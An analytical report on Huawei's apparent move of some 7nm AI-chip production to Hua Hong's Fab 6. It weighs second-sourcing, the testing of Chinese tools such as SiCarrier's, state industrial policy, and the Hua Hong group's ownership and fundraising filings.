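Huawei regained access to TSMC-made dies for its AI chips for a time. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that were later found in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TechInsights and TSMC discovered the arrangement in 2024, and TSMC stopped the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

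By then Huawei had a large stock. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million in Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million chips if Huawei used none in other products and lost none in packaging.

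The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). In April 2025 two people told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The $1 billion figure is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the wafers cost about $500 million. A possible fine of that size gives TSMC a strong reason to check who its Chinese customers are.

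Research at Fab 6 reportedly began in 2025, soon after this source closed. The timing fits the dependence explanation, because SMIC had just become Huawei's only source of new AI dies, but it fits a wafer shortage equally well. Biren's experience is slightly better evidence that chip designers want alternatives after losing a supplier. Biren lost access to TSMC after the United States blacklisted it in 2023, and it is the only company Dawn's report named as using Hua Hong's line for a prototype.

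### What a second source gives a buyer

The obvious benefit of a second foundry is continued supply. Chip factories are fragile and slow to repair. A fire in March 2021 stopped production in one clean room of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas for about a month, and output took around three months to return to normal. A buyer with a second foundry can order more from it during such a disruption, if that foundry has spare capacity and already has a working version of the chip.

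A second line making a few thousand wafers a month could not replace SMIC, but it would still have some value to Huawei because expanding a working process is much easier than developing a new one. Huawei went almost three years between TSMC's last shipment and the first SMIC-made 7nm phone chip. If SMIC had been running a small 7nm line for Huawei in 2020, the gap would probably have been much shorter.

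A second supplier also helps Huawei negotiate price and allocation with SMIC, because Huawei can threaten to move orders instead of having to accept SMIC's terms or go without 7nm chips. The threat is weak today, since Hua Hong can make few wafers and SMIC could sell Huawei's share of its capacity to other designers who want it, as TSMC did in 2020. However, Huawei is SMIC's largest 7nm customer and reportedly helps improve its process, so SMIC has reasons to keep it happy even without a competitor.

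The third benefit is that using two foundries would help Huawei find the cause of low yields. When a chip's yield is poor at one foundry, the designer may not know whether the circuit or the factory is at fault. If one type of memory block fails at both foundries, the design is probably to blame, and if it fails at only one, engineers can look for the problem in that factory's process. Analysts say SMIC's yields are low, so Huawei could use this information, and it would start to get it from test wafers, long before Hua Hong could make chips in volume.

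How much protection Hua Hong offers depends on what goes wrong:

| Event | Would Hua Hong help? |
|---|---|
| Fire or contamination at one SMIC plant | Yes, if it has a finished design and spare capacity |
| US action against SMIC alone | Yes, with the same conditions |
| SMIC gives more wafers to Huawei's rivals | Yes, up to the size of Hua Hong's line |
| A power failure or lockdown across Shanghai | Probably not, since SMIC also has advanced production there |
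| A ban on tools, parts or materials for all advanced Chinese foundries | Only if Hua Hong relies on them less than SMIC |
| A shortage of high-bandwidth memory | No |

SMIC has more than one factory, so it can give Huawei some protection against a local accident. The better reasons for Huawei to go to another company are that Washington could single out SMIC and that SMIC could favour other customers.

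### What it costs to move a chip

Engineers first describe a chip's logic in a specialised programming language. This description specifies what the circuit does but not its physical layout, so Huawei could reuse most of it at any foundry.

The work that follows is much less portable. Software translates the logic into standard cells, which are small predesigned circuits that each do one simple job, such as storing a bit. The cells come from a library made for one process. They sit in rows, and their height depends on the metal pitch, the spacing of the metal lines. A six-line cell is 195nm tall on SMIC's N+3 process, which has a 32.5nm pitch, but 240nm tall on an older type of 7nm process with a 40nm pitch. To move a design to another process, engineers would have to place the cells again, reroute the wires between them, and check that every signal still arrives on time.

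The on-chip memory and the circuits that exchange data with external memory need more than that, because they depend closely on how individual transistors behave and engineers draw much of their layout by hand. Huawei would need new versions of these parts from Hua Hong, another supplier or its own staff.

The masks come next. A set for a 7nm chip costs something like $10 million, and more if the process uses many exposures. Prototype wafers then take roughly three months to make. If the engineers find a serious mistake, they need at least some new masks and another round of wafers. Once the prototype works, Huawei has to qualify it by running samples at high temperature for weeks to look for early failures and by testing the chip in complete servers. The whole job could easily take a year.

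A less dense process would also make every chip more expensive. If moving from a 32.5nm to a 40nm metal pitch made the cells taller and changed nothing else, a 400 square millimetre die made entirely of such cells would grow to about 490. With the earlier example's 0.2 defects per square centimetre, its yield would fall from 45 to about 37 per cent. Since fewer dies would also fit on each wafer, Huawei would get about a third fewer working dies per wafer.

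The time needed to move a chip design to Hua Hong is probably a bigger problem than the cost. If the move cost $100 million, a made-up but plausible figure, and Huawei then sold 1.5 million of the chips, it would add only about $67 to the cost of a chip that sells for thousands of dollars. But Huawei now replaces its AI chips about once a year. If it began moving the Ascend 950 in late 2026 and needed a year, it would finish after both versions of the 960 were due.

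Huawei could avoid much of the duplicated work by giving each foundry different chips. Hua Hong might make one Ascend model and SMIC the rest, which would fit Freifeld's report of a partial move. Huawei would gain some bargaining power and experience with a second process. But it would have less protection, because if SMIC stopped production, Huawei would have no other source for the chips designed only for SMIC.

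### Apple's A9

Apple used full dual sourcing in 2015, when both Samsung and TSMC made the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s. Samsung used its 14nm process and TSMC its 16nm process, so Apple had to pay for two physical designs, two sets of masks and two rounds of testing for what customers would regard as one chip.

The teardown firm Chipworks, which later became part of TechInsights, measured Samsung's die at 96 square millimetres and TSMC's at 104.5, about 9 per cent larger. Apple sold phones with either version under the same name and at the same price.

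Owners soon began comparing them. In some tests that kept the processor busy until the battery was empty, phones with the TSMC version lasted well over an hour longer, although that version had a larger die and a process name that suggested older technology. Apple replied that such tests did not represent normal use, in which battery life across its phones varied by only 2 to 3 per cent. The test results and Apple's figure could both be right, since a phone's processor is idle most of the time. An AI chip in a data centre runs under heavy load for most of the day, so a similar difference between two versions of an Ascend would affect electricity bills and how fast the chips could run without overheating.

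Apple had advantages that Huawei lacks. Both of its foundries could already make chips in huge numbers, and Apple sold 13 million of the new phones in the first three days, so the extra design cost per phone was very small. Even so, Apple gave the next processor, the A10, to TSMC alone.

Huawei may already have had one AI chip made by two foundries. Epoch AI says that many of the Ascend 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which implies that SMIC made the others. If so, Huawei has experience preparing a chip for two foundries, though it is unclear how much of the layout the two versions shared.

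### Could Hua Hong copy SMIC's process?

Moving a chip would be far cheaper if Hua Hong's process followed the same design rules as SMIC's. There is a precedent from 2014, when GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, licensed Samsung's 14nm process and the two companies offered customers a common design kit so that either could make the same chip. Their factories could use different machines as long as they produced wires of the same dimensions and transistors that behaved in nearly the same way.

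heise's suggestion that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's 7nm process remains conjecture, since no better evidence has appeared.

Huawei would be the most obvious link between the two foundries. It knows SMIC's process from years of designing for it, and it reportedly had engineers beside the production line. It would also benefit most from shared design rules. But SMIC has little commercial reason to give its most valuable technology to a competitor, and would probably need payment, government pressure, or both. Huawei might instead help Hua Hong imitate the process without SMIC's agreement, but that would risk a dispute with the supplier it depends on most.

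If Hua Hong is copying an SMIC process, it also matters which one. The Ascend 950 and 960 use N+3. A copy of the older N+2 would be easier to make, but it would suit designs that Huawei is about to retire, and Huawei would still have to redo most of the physical design for its current chips.

### Two foundries under the same export controls

A single US decision could damage both Hua Hong and SMIC, because both are Chinese companies with ties to the state and both need equipment that the United States and its allies can withhold. SMIC prints its 7nm chips with ASML's machines, and heise suspects that Hua Hong may do the same. In 2024 the United States was pressing the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to stop servicing equipment in Chinese factories, according to Lim. Without servicing and spare parts, even machines that a foundry already owns gradually become unreliable.

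A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the chance in a given year that one foundry fails for reasons of its own, and c the chance that something stops both. If either foundry could supply everything Huawei needs, the chance of losing all supply is

with one foundry: 1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)

with two foundries: 1 − (1 − s²)(1 − c)

Suppose the chance that a foundry fails on its own, s, is 9 per cent, and the chance that a shared cause stops both foundries, c, is 1 per cent. Adding a second foundry then cuts the risk of losing all supply from 9.9 per cent to 1.8 per cent. If s is 1 per cent and c is 9 per cent, the risk falls only to 9.0 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but Huawei's history suggests that government action, which could stop both foundries, is a bigger threat than a fire at one of them.

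The US letters of April 2026 strengthen the objection. They came about six weeks after Reuters revealed the 7nm work, well before Hua Hong was due to make chips in volume. A halt like this hurts a foundry that is still equipping its line more than one whose machines are already running, so Hua Hong may be the more vulnerable of the two for now. The companies' links to the state also weaken Huawei's bargaining position, since officials could decide how the two foundries allocate scarce wafers.

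The best reply is that Huawei has no safer choice. It cannot use TSMC or Samsung, so any second supplier has to be in China, and imperfect protection may still be worth a modest investment. The three plants reportedly dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would also be in China and need similar equipment.

US controls have not affected every Chinese foundry at the same time or in the same way. The April letters named two Hua Hong sites and went to particular toolmakers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Freifeld that the letters would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. As long as the US restricts factories one by one, two foundries will have different stocks of machines and parts, so one may keep working when the other cannot.

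The reply is much stronger if Hua Hong uses a different mix of equipment from SMIC. Freifeld reported that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American tools with tools from other foreign or Chinese companies. A production line that ran mainly on Chinese machines could keep running under a foreign ban that slowly shut down SMIC's lines. If Fab 6 depends on the same foreign machines as SMIC, Hua Hong mainly protects Huawei against problems specific to SMIC.

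## The case that Huawei wants a place to prove Chinese-made chip tools

Chinese toolmakers need a running factory to make their machines reliable enough for Chinese foundries to use in place of foreign ones. Huawei may have gone to Hua Hong partly to secure such a factory for the toolmakers it backs, above all SiCarrier. If so, the 7nm wafers would be useful even if few of the chips on them worked, because engineers could learn from each batch what to fix in the machines.

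The direct evidence comes from one anonymous person, who told Reuters that SiCarrier had supported the research at Fab 6 and had tested its equipment at a facility in Shenzhen in 2025. It is not publicly known which machines SiCarrier tested or whether any then went to Shanghai. A September 2025 TrendForce report makes the connection more believable. Citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, it listed both SMIC and Hua Hong as SiCarrier customers, but it did not identify which Hua Hong plants had ordered SiCarrier's machines.

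### How a factory qualifies a new tool

A toolmaker can show in its own laboratory that an etching machine cuts a trench to the right depth, but a foundry needs the machine to cut the same trench on every wafer for months. To test this, engineers first run blank wafers through the machine and count the particles on them before and after. They then etch test patterns, measure the results at many points on each wafer and adjust settings such as gas flow, pressure, power and time. After that, they send half of each batch of product wafers through the established machine and half through the new one, keeping every other step the same.

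Split batches require many wafers. Suppose the line has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, as in the earlier example, and the new machine adds 0.02. The yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would fall from 45 to 41.5 per cent. A wafer holds about 140 such dies, so the foundry would have to put about 23 wafers through each machine to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The real number would be higher, because wafers also differ for reasons unrelated to the machine. The engineers would also have to wait up to three months for finished wafers, and repeat the comparison after any large change to the recipe.

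Proving an etching or deposition tool on a leading-edge line normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools* (2026). The article reports that Richard Chang, who founded SMIC, and Gerald Yin, who runs AMEC, China's leading maker of etching tools, appeared together on Chinese state television in May 2026 and asked Chinese factories to give domestic machines more time on their production lines. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk. Yin said that even new systems from the largest foreign toolmakers need two to three years of tuning at leading factories.

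Foundries have good reasons to refuse to test a new machine. It takes up clean-room space and engineers' time, the wafers it processes may be unsellable, and if it is dirty it can contaminate machines further down the line. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC lost yield in 2025 because of problems with equipment maintenance and validation. SMIC also has customers waiting for its 7nm wafers, whereas Hua Hong's new line has no known volume orders to disrupt.

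TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) identifies the lack of a close feedback loop between toolmakers and factories as the critical barrier to qualifying Chinese tools for advanced processes. Huawei is unusually well placed to provide one because its chip designers can work out which circuits failed, Hua Hong's engineers can trace the failure to a process step, and SiCarrier can change the machine.

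### SiCarrier

SiCarrier was founded in 2021. *China's Chip cities* (Stokols, 2026) reports that the Chinese corporate registry lists Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a municipal investment company, as its sole owner. But industry executives told Reuters (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made chip tools, and one source said Huawei had seconded several people to it from HiSilicon. The United States put SiCarrier on the Entity List in December 2024, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of its other names.

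Huawei says it is not affiliated with SiCarrier. The ownership records are consistent with that denial, and the US government did not publish the evidence behind the alias. The evidence that the two companies work closely together is much stronger than the evidence that Huawei controls SiCarrier.

SiCarrier first drew wide attention in March 2025, when it showed a catalogue of about 30 machines at the Semicon China trade fair. Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full-spectrum of chipmaking equipment* describes what was in it:

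| Process step | SiCarrier's products in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Adding material | Machines for epitaxy (growing crystal layers) and for chemical, physical and atomic layer deposition |
| Removing material | Etching machines |
| Heating | Annealing machines |
| Inspection and measurement | Optical inspection of blank and patterned wafers, atomic force microscopes, instruments for film thickness and composition |
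| Electrical testing | Testers, mostly for power chips |
| Lithography | None shown |
| Ion implantation | None listed |

Two sources told Pan and colleagues in 2025 that most of these machines were still under development and not ready for production. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein thought it nearly impossible that such a young company had finished verifying machines this complex. But TechInsights' *Inside SiCarrier's Ambitious WFE Roadmap* (2025) says leading Chinese factories had already bought some of the company's inspection and measurement tools.

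Money does not seem to be SiCarrier's main problem. In 2025 its owner was trying to raise $2.8 billion by selling about a quarter of a unit that excluded the lithography business. Jiemian's sources put its orders above 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) and its expected 2026 revenue at 7.5 billion yuan. AMEC, which is 17 years older, had revenue of 12.4 billion yuan in 2025.

Three sources told Pan and colleagues that some foundries were reluctant to use SiCarrier's machines because Huawei might learn their trade secrets. A machine's recipe contains much of what a foundry knows about a process step, and the toolmaker's engineers need to see the recipe to improve the machine. This should matter less at Fab 6, because Huawei is reportedly helping to develop the process there and would know much of it anyway. That gives SiCarrier a reason to prefer Hua Hong's 7nm line to other factories with spare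 room.

### SiCarrier's patents on multiple patterning

Pan and colleagues reviewed 92 Chinese patents that SiCarrier companies filed between October 2022 and March 2025. The patents covered measurement, etching and deposition machines, components for deep-ultraviolet lithography, and multiple-patterning methods. These methods depend more on deposition and etching, which SiCarrier's machines are meant to do, than on the scanner.

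The best-known patent describes a way of running the film sequence twice, which makes four lines from every one the scanner printed. Cutting those lines into pieces can take many extra masks. chentfred, in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, explains how SiCarrier makes some of the cuts halfway through:

1. The first mask prints the temporary lines, and a film leaves walls on their sides.
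2. After removing the temporary lines, the factory uses a second mask to cut the walls wherever a break is needed.
3. A second film covers the cut walls, and another material fills the trenches that remain.
4. A third mask marks the places in the filling where the final etch must not go through.
5. The final etch transfers the finished pattern into the layer below.

In chentfred's example, three masks are enough for lines 28nm apart, about what a 5nm process needs. The scanner only has to print a pitch of 112nm, well above the 71nm minimum for an immersion machine. This saves masks, but the chip designer can't place the breaks in neighbouring lines too close together.

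The method would be most useful to Hua Hong for a process as dense as SMIC's N+3, or for a later move to 5nm. A patent also does not show that a factory can use the method at a reasonable yield. Intel had trouble when it tried quadruple patterning in volume production of its 10nm chips, according to Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi patterning to bypass EUV*.

### Other plants with reported links to Huawei

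Hua Hong would not be the first chipmaker to get this kind of help. At the end of 2024, Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reported that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as TSMC, Intel and Applied Materials, and was sending teams of them to its manufacturing partners. They sat in on technical meetings and helped to solve production problems. The plants with reported links to Huawei include:

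| Company or site | Reported purpose | Evidence of a link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Guanlan, Shenzhen | 7nm phone and AI chips | Financial Times sources, site visits and satellite images; the operator is disputed |
| SiEn, Qingdao | Foundry; testing 14nm production in 2024 and aiming for 7nm | Nikkei Asia's sources; US Entity List |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | Memory, including research on high-bandwidth memory | Nikkei Asia's sources; US Entity List |
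| Pengxinxu (PST), Shenzhen | Phone chips | Korean media reports; US Entity List |
| PengXinWei (PXW), Shenzhen | Foundry | Korean media reports; a former Huawei executive founded it |
| DGGMT, Dongguan | Phone chips | Korean media reports |

*Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* (Tsai and Li, 2025) makes the widest claim, that Huawei controls seven companies with 11 plants. Tsai and Li took it from South Korean media that quoted unnamed people in the industry. The count does not match the article's own figures, which assign nine production plants to SiEn, PXW and PST and another three to SwaySure. The article also says at least five plants have processes finer than 7nm, including some run by SiEn, which had been testing 14nm only months before. The count deserves little trust, although there is good evidence that some kind of network exists.

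US officials treated SiEn, SwaySure and Pengxinxu as a group in the December 2024 listing. ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) describes such listings as close to official confirmation that the companies form one network, but the Bureau of Industry and Security found only a "significant risk" that the companies would contribute to Huawei's efforts. A supplier can do that without Huawei owning or running it. Huawei denies that it operates the plants.

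The Guanlan site matters most here. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* (2025) summarised the Financial Times report of three neighbouring plants there, one belonging to Huawei and the others run by SiCarrier and SwaySure. Tsai and Li's sources thought the supposed Huawei plant was more likely SwaySure's, and also mentioned a SwaySure plant that used only SiCarrier's tools. The claim about the tools is hard to take literally because SiCarrier's catalogue had no lithography machine or ion implanter, but a plant with many SiCarrier tools would already give Huawei much of what it might want from Hua Hong.

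### Why Huawei would still need Hua Hong

Faults in a machine are hard to trace in a new plant where all the others are new too, because a failed wafer could be due to any of dozens of tools or to the process itself. Fab 6 has been making 28nm and 22nm chips with machines its engineers know well, so they can replace one machine at a time and compare the results with earlier ones. If a new tool etches or deposits reliably at 28nm, they have some of the evidence they need before trying it at 7nm.

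Hua Hong also has the large permanent staff that a factory needs to keep hundreds of machines stable around the clock. Huawei's visiting specialists can solve particular problems but cannot easily replace that staff. Approval by an established foundry would help SiCarrier sell to other foundries, which might discount good results from a plant they believe Huawei controls.

SMIC would be better still, since it has the same advantages and several years' experience at 7nm, which Hua Hong lacks. SMIC is already testing a Chinese lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a company in which SiCarrier holds shares, so Huawei did not need Hua Hong to get Chinese tools into an advanced factory. But Hua Hong could offer a production line where trials compete less with customers' orders.

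### What Chinese tools could do at 7nm in 2026

National averages are weak evidence of what Chinese tools can do at 7nm. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that Chinese machines made up 35 per cent of the chip equipment used in China in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 2024, according to the China Semiconductor Industry Association. In TechInsights data, their share of China's purchases of wafer-making equipment was only 11.3 per cent in 2024. The two figures probably measure different things, and much of the progress has been in older processes. A production line also needs every main step, so strong tools for one step do not make up for a gap in another.

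Lithography is the biggest gap. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng had designed its immersion scanner for 28nm and that SMIC hoped to make 7nm chips with it through multiple patterning. Early results were promising, but the scanner still used some imported parts, and such machines usually need at least a year of adjustment.

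By May 2026 the outlook was more modest. Tom's Hardware compared the machine to a model that ASML introduced in 2008 and wrote that SMIC was thought to be aiming to use it for 28nm production in 2027. The site thought lithography below 10nm on purely Chinese equipment was unlikely before 2030. Reports in July that a Chinese immersion machine had entered mass production are encouraging for the toolmaker, but a factory would still have to qualify the machine for 7nm.

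Extreme-ultraviolet machines are further off. A prototype in Shenzhen can generate the light but had not made a working chip by December 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The official target for chips was 2028, but people involved thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes working on the project, according to Asia Times' summary of the Reuters investigation. Huawei's interest in Chinese tools therefore extends well beyond its work with Hua Hong.

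Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching. AMEC says that SMIC has bought at least 800 of its machines and that TSMC's supply chain uses its technology down to 3nm, although TSMC has not confirmed how much it relies on them. AMEC's accounts are firmer evidence. Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* (2026) reports that AMEC's profit quadrupled to 2.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, largely because it shipped many more high-end etching machines for advanced logic and memory chips. Chinese factories are evidently buying these machines for demanding work, so AMEC could probably supply the machines for many of the etching steps at 7nm.

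The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that Chinese companies had 10 per cent of the 2024 world market for physical vapour deposition tools and 7 per cent for chemical vapour deposition. They had less than 1 per cent for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film almost one layer of atoms at a time. Multiple patterning relies on atomic layer deposition because the thickness of the film on the temporary lines sets the width of the final ones. If the film is meant to be 20nm thick, an error of 5 per cent makes a line 1nm too wide or too narrow. SiCarrier offers atomic layer deposition machines, which may be among the tools that would gain most from time on a 7nm line. However, market shares lag behind technical progress, and Chinese machines may have improved since 2024.

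Inspection is also weak, but SiCarrier has a better chance there because no Chinese company dominates the market. TrendForce reported in September 2026 that Wellrun, a Chinese company, was making progress with electron microscopes that measure the width of circuit lines, which it described as among the tools for which China depends most on foreign suppliers. Weak inspection also slows work on other tools, because engineers need to measure precisely what a recipe did before they can improve it.

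Ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, is the hardest step to assess. China has specialist makers of implanters, including Kingstone, which the United States added to the Entity List in December 2024. There is little public evidence that their machines are used in 7nm production.

Chinese state media are more confident. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) repeats AMEC's claim that its etching and deposition are precise to the atomic level. In the Global Times, Ma wrote that the chip designer MetaX had put a processor into mass production in May 2026 with "an entirely domestic manufacturing process". That phrase may mean only that a Chinese foundry made the processor, possibly with foreign machines. An economist quoted in the same article conceded that advanced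 manufacturing still lags behind global leaders.

### Can one line prove tools and supply Huawei?

Hua Hong's first 7nm line is unlikely to use only Chinese tools, given the state of Chinese lithography alone. The reporting also doesn't support claims that the line runs mostly on Chinese tools, since Reuters could not determine the main equipment suppliers. The US letters of April 2026 suggest that Hua Hong was still buying foreign machines. A mix of Chinese and foreign machines would fit well with the explanation that Huawei wants to test Chinese tools, because engineers need established machines for comparison.

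Testing tools conflicts with making chips in volume, and the conflict gets worse as the line uses more unproven machines at once. In a split trial, only the 23 wafers that go through the new machine face an extra risk, which is less than 1 per cent of the wafers on a line processing 3,000 a month. Twenty such trials in the same month would put about 15 per cent of the wafers at risk, which Huawei might accept in order to get better tools. If Hua Hong had to use unproven machines for many steps, with no established ones beside them, every wafer would be at risk, and yields could be too low for a useful supply of AI chips.

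The timing is also awkward, because a machine that arrived at Fab 6 in mid-2025 would normally finish qualification between the end of 2026 and mid-2027. Hua Hong's target of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 therefore makes more sense if foreign machines do most of the processing at first and Chinese ones gradually take over.

A wish to test tools also doesn't explain why Huawei would move part of its AI chip production, as Freifeld reported in April. Huawei could send test designs to Fab 6 and keep all its orders at SMIC. Real orders become useful later, when a tool has to run for months at full speed on wafers meant for sale. DIGITIMES's *China's chip-equipment push moves from trials to scale* (2026) describes the Chinese tool industry as entering that stage. But Huawei would be taking a considerable risk with scarce AI chips if testing were its only reason to move them.

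## The case that the state is building a second advanced foundry and Huawei is one participant

Huawei would have more reason to move production of scarce AI chips to an unproven line if the government wanted a second advanced foundry and needed a large customer to get it started. A new line improves by processing many wafers, and few Chinese designers besides Huawei could place steady orders. On this view, the project belongs to the Shanghai government, which owns Hua Hong Group, and the central government, which wants more advanced chips from every company able to make them. Huawei would contribute know-how and orders, and other designers could use the line too.

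This explains why the line exists and who pays for it, but not what Huawei gains, so it is compatible with the other three explanations. It conflicts with them mainly over who decides what the line makes and for whom.

### The national targets

In February 2026, TrendForce summarised a Nikkei report that China aimed to raise its output of relatively advanced chips from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years. These figures are almost certainly monthly, because Huawei's chips alone probably need 14,000 to 16,000 wafers a month, and a national output of 20,000 a year would cover less than two months of that.

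Hua Hong's first line would contribute little to that goal. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 wafers a month, the line would provide less than 4 per cent of the increase. If SMIC reached 70,000 a month, the unsourced target in the TMTPost column, other companies would have to supply the remaining 30,000. Hua Hong and the plants reportedly dedicated to Huawei could provide some of that.

An expansion of this size needs state money whoever leads it. Hua Hong's newest factory in Wuxi gives a rough idea of the cost. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Major Transactions in Relation to the JV Agreement, the JV Investment Agreement* (2023), a circular to shareholders, budgets $6.7 billion for 83,000 wafers a month at 65/55nm to 40nm, or about $81,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. If a 7nm line costs three times as much per wafer of capacity, Hua Hong's first 3,000 wafers a month would cost about $730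 million, and the national increase of 80,000 would cost about $19 billion.

Using Hua Hong as well as SMIC to meet the target protects the government if either company fails. Shanghai also has a reason to prefer Hua Hong, because it owns that company outright, while SMIC has no controlling shareholder. Nikkei's report of government pressure on the main chipmakers supports this explanation, although it too rests on unnamed sources.

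The two foundries also appear to cooperate. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in May that SMIC and Hua Hong Group were jointly setting up a materials supply platform in Shanghai to reduce the industry's reliance on the United States. This makes some state coordination between the two competitors more believable, although buying materials together requires much less cooperation than sharing a 7nm process.

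### Who owns the 7nm line

Hua Hong Group belongs entirely to Shanghai's state-asset commission, the city body that holds the government's shares in companies. According to the 2023 circular, the commission held 51.59 per cent directly and the rest through three companies it wholly owned.

The group has divided its foundry business in two. In a May 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, Hua Hong Semiconductor, the listed company, said that it handles processes of 40nm and above, while another company controlled by the group and that company's subsidiaries handle those below 40nm. It called the other company only "Company A" and gave no reason for withholding the name, though it named the group's property manager and a distributor of electronic parts. According to a legal opinion prepared for Hua Hong Semiconductor, Company A controls Huali Integrated Circuit and a second chipmaker, identified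 only as "Company B".

None of these documents identifies the owner of Fab 6, but they leave few candidates. Reuters counted seven factories in the group:

| Factory | Processes | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs 1, 2 and 3, Shanghai | 90nm and older | Listed company |
| Fab 5, Shanghai | 55nm to 40nm | Huali Microelectronics, part of the listed company since September 2026 (inferred from its processes) |
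| Fab 6, Shanghai | 28nm and 22nm; 7nm reported | Company A or one of its subsidiaries (inferred) |
| Fab 7, Wuxi | 90nm to 55nm | Listed company |
| Fab 9, Wuxi | 65nm to 40nm | Listed company |

Hua Hong Semiconductor's results for the third quarter of 2026 support the inference. After buying Huali Microelectronics, the listed company counted only one factory in Shanghai that uses 12-inch wafers. That must be Fab 5, so Fab 6 is still outside the company.

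Huali Integrated Circuit is the most likely direct owner of Fab 6. The company was founded in 2016 and was already processing wafers for Huali Microelectronics before the purchase, so it must have a working factory. Company B can't be ruled out as the owner, because almost nothing about it is public.

Company A probably came out of a corporate split in 2025. Huali Integrated Circuit used to be a subsidiary of Huali Microelectronics. In August 2025, according to the financial adviser's report on Hua Hong Semiconductor's purchase, Huali Microelectronics transferred its shareholdings in other companies to a new company with the same owners in the same proportions. Eight days after the split took effect, Hua Hong Semiconductor's board first considered buying what remained of Huali Microelectronics. The split allowed the group to sell its older factory to the listed company and keep the advanced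 business private. Because Company A is private, it does not have to publish accounts that would show what the 7nm line costs.

### The purchase and the 7.556 billion yuan

Reuters connected the 7nm work with a fundraising by the listed company, but the filings show that the money was for things other than the 7nm line. The March Reuters report, as Dawn printed it, said the development followed the company's December 2025 announcement that it would buy a controlling stake in Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan ($1.10 billion) for technological upgrades and research "at the foundry", which a reader could easily take to include the 7nm line.

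The confusion comes from the name Huali. The listed company bought Huali Microelectronics, which has no process finer than 40nm. Hua Hong Group promised this sale when the listed company sold shares in Shanghai in 2023, before the reported 7nm research began. It agreed to complete the transfer within three years because the two companies competed at 65/55nm and 40nm.

The purchase gave the sellers no cash to spend on a 7nm line. *收购华力微！“半导体巨头”华虹宏力股本完成变更，12英寸产能迎来补强* (黄, 2026) reported the purchase's completion in September 2026. The listed company acquired 97.4988 per cent of Huali Microelectronics for 8.268 billion yuan, paid entirely in new shares. Hua Hong Group must hold its new shares for three years. The Shanghai chip fund, the second-largest seller, can sell its shares after six months. They would be worth about 3.9 billion yuan at the price investors paid in November. The fund could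 put that money into advanced chips from the spring of 2027, but there is no report that it plans to.

The 7.556 billion yuan came from a separate sale of shares to 24 investors, who had paid by 19 November 2026, according to Hua Hong Semiconductor. By then the 7nm research had reportedly been under way for most of a year at least. Morgan Stanley, UBS and J.P. Morgan together took about 22 per cent of the shares, and state investors from Wuxi and Shanghai's Pudong district also took part. The listed company told the exchange how it would use the money:

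| Use | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Replacing and upgrading equipment at Huali Microelectronics | 765 |
| A new production line for image sensors | 2,530 |
| Equipment for developing and making power-management chips | 352 |
| Licensed circuit designs for the same chips | 210 |
| Repaying debt | 675 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3,025 |
| Total | 7,556 |

Nearly half the money, 3.7 billion yuan, is for debt, working capital and fees. These are the least specific uses, but the listed company restricted this money to itself and its wholly owned subsidiaries, which do not include Company A. It also has little to spare for anyone else, since it estimated a shortfall of 14.9 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028, mostly because of its own factories and loans.

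One part of the plan does send money to the advanced side of the group. The new image-sensor line will do backside processing, which means turning the sensor wafer over and thinning it so that light reaches the sensor without passing through the wiring. Huali Integrated Circuit has been doing this work for Huali Microelectronics and has no other customer for it. Huali Microelectronics plans to buy some of Huali Integrated Circuit's machines, which originally cost 559 million yuan. Even at that price, the payment would be only 7 per cent of the money raised.

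The floor space may matter more than the payment. If the machines are in Fab 6, removing them would free clean-room space that the group could use for 7nm. But the company expects to finish the new image-sensor line in 2027, so the space would probably open up too late for the 2026 target.

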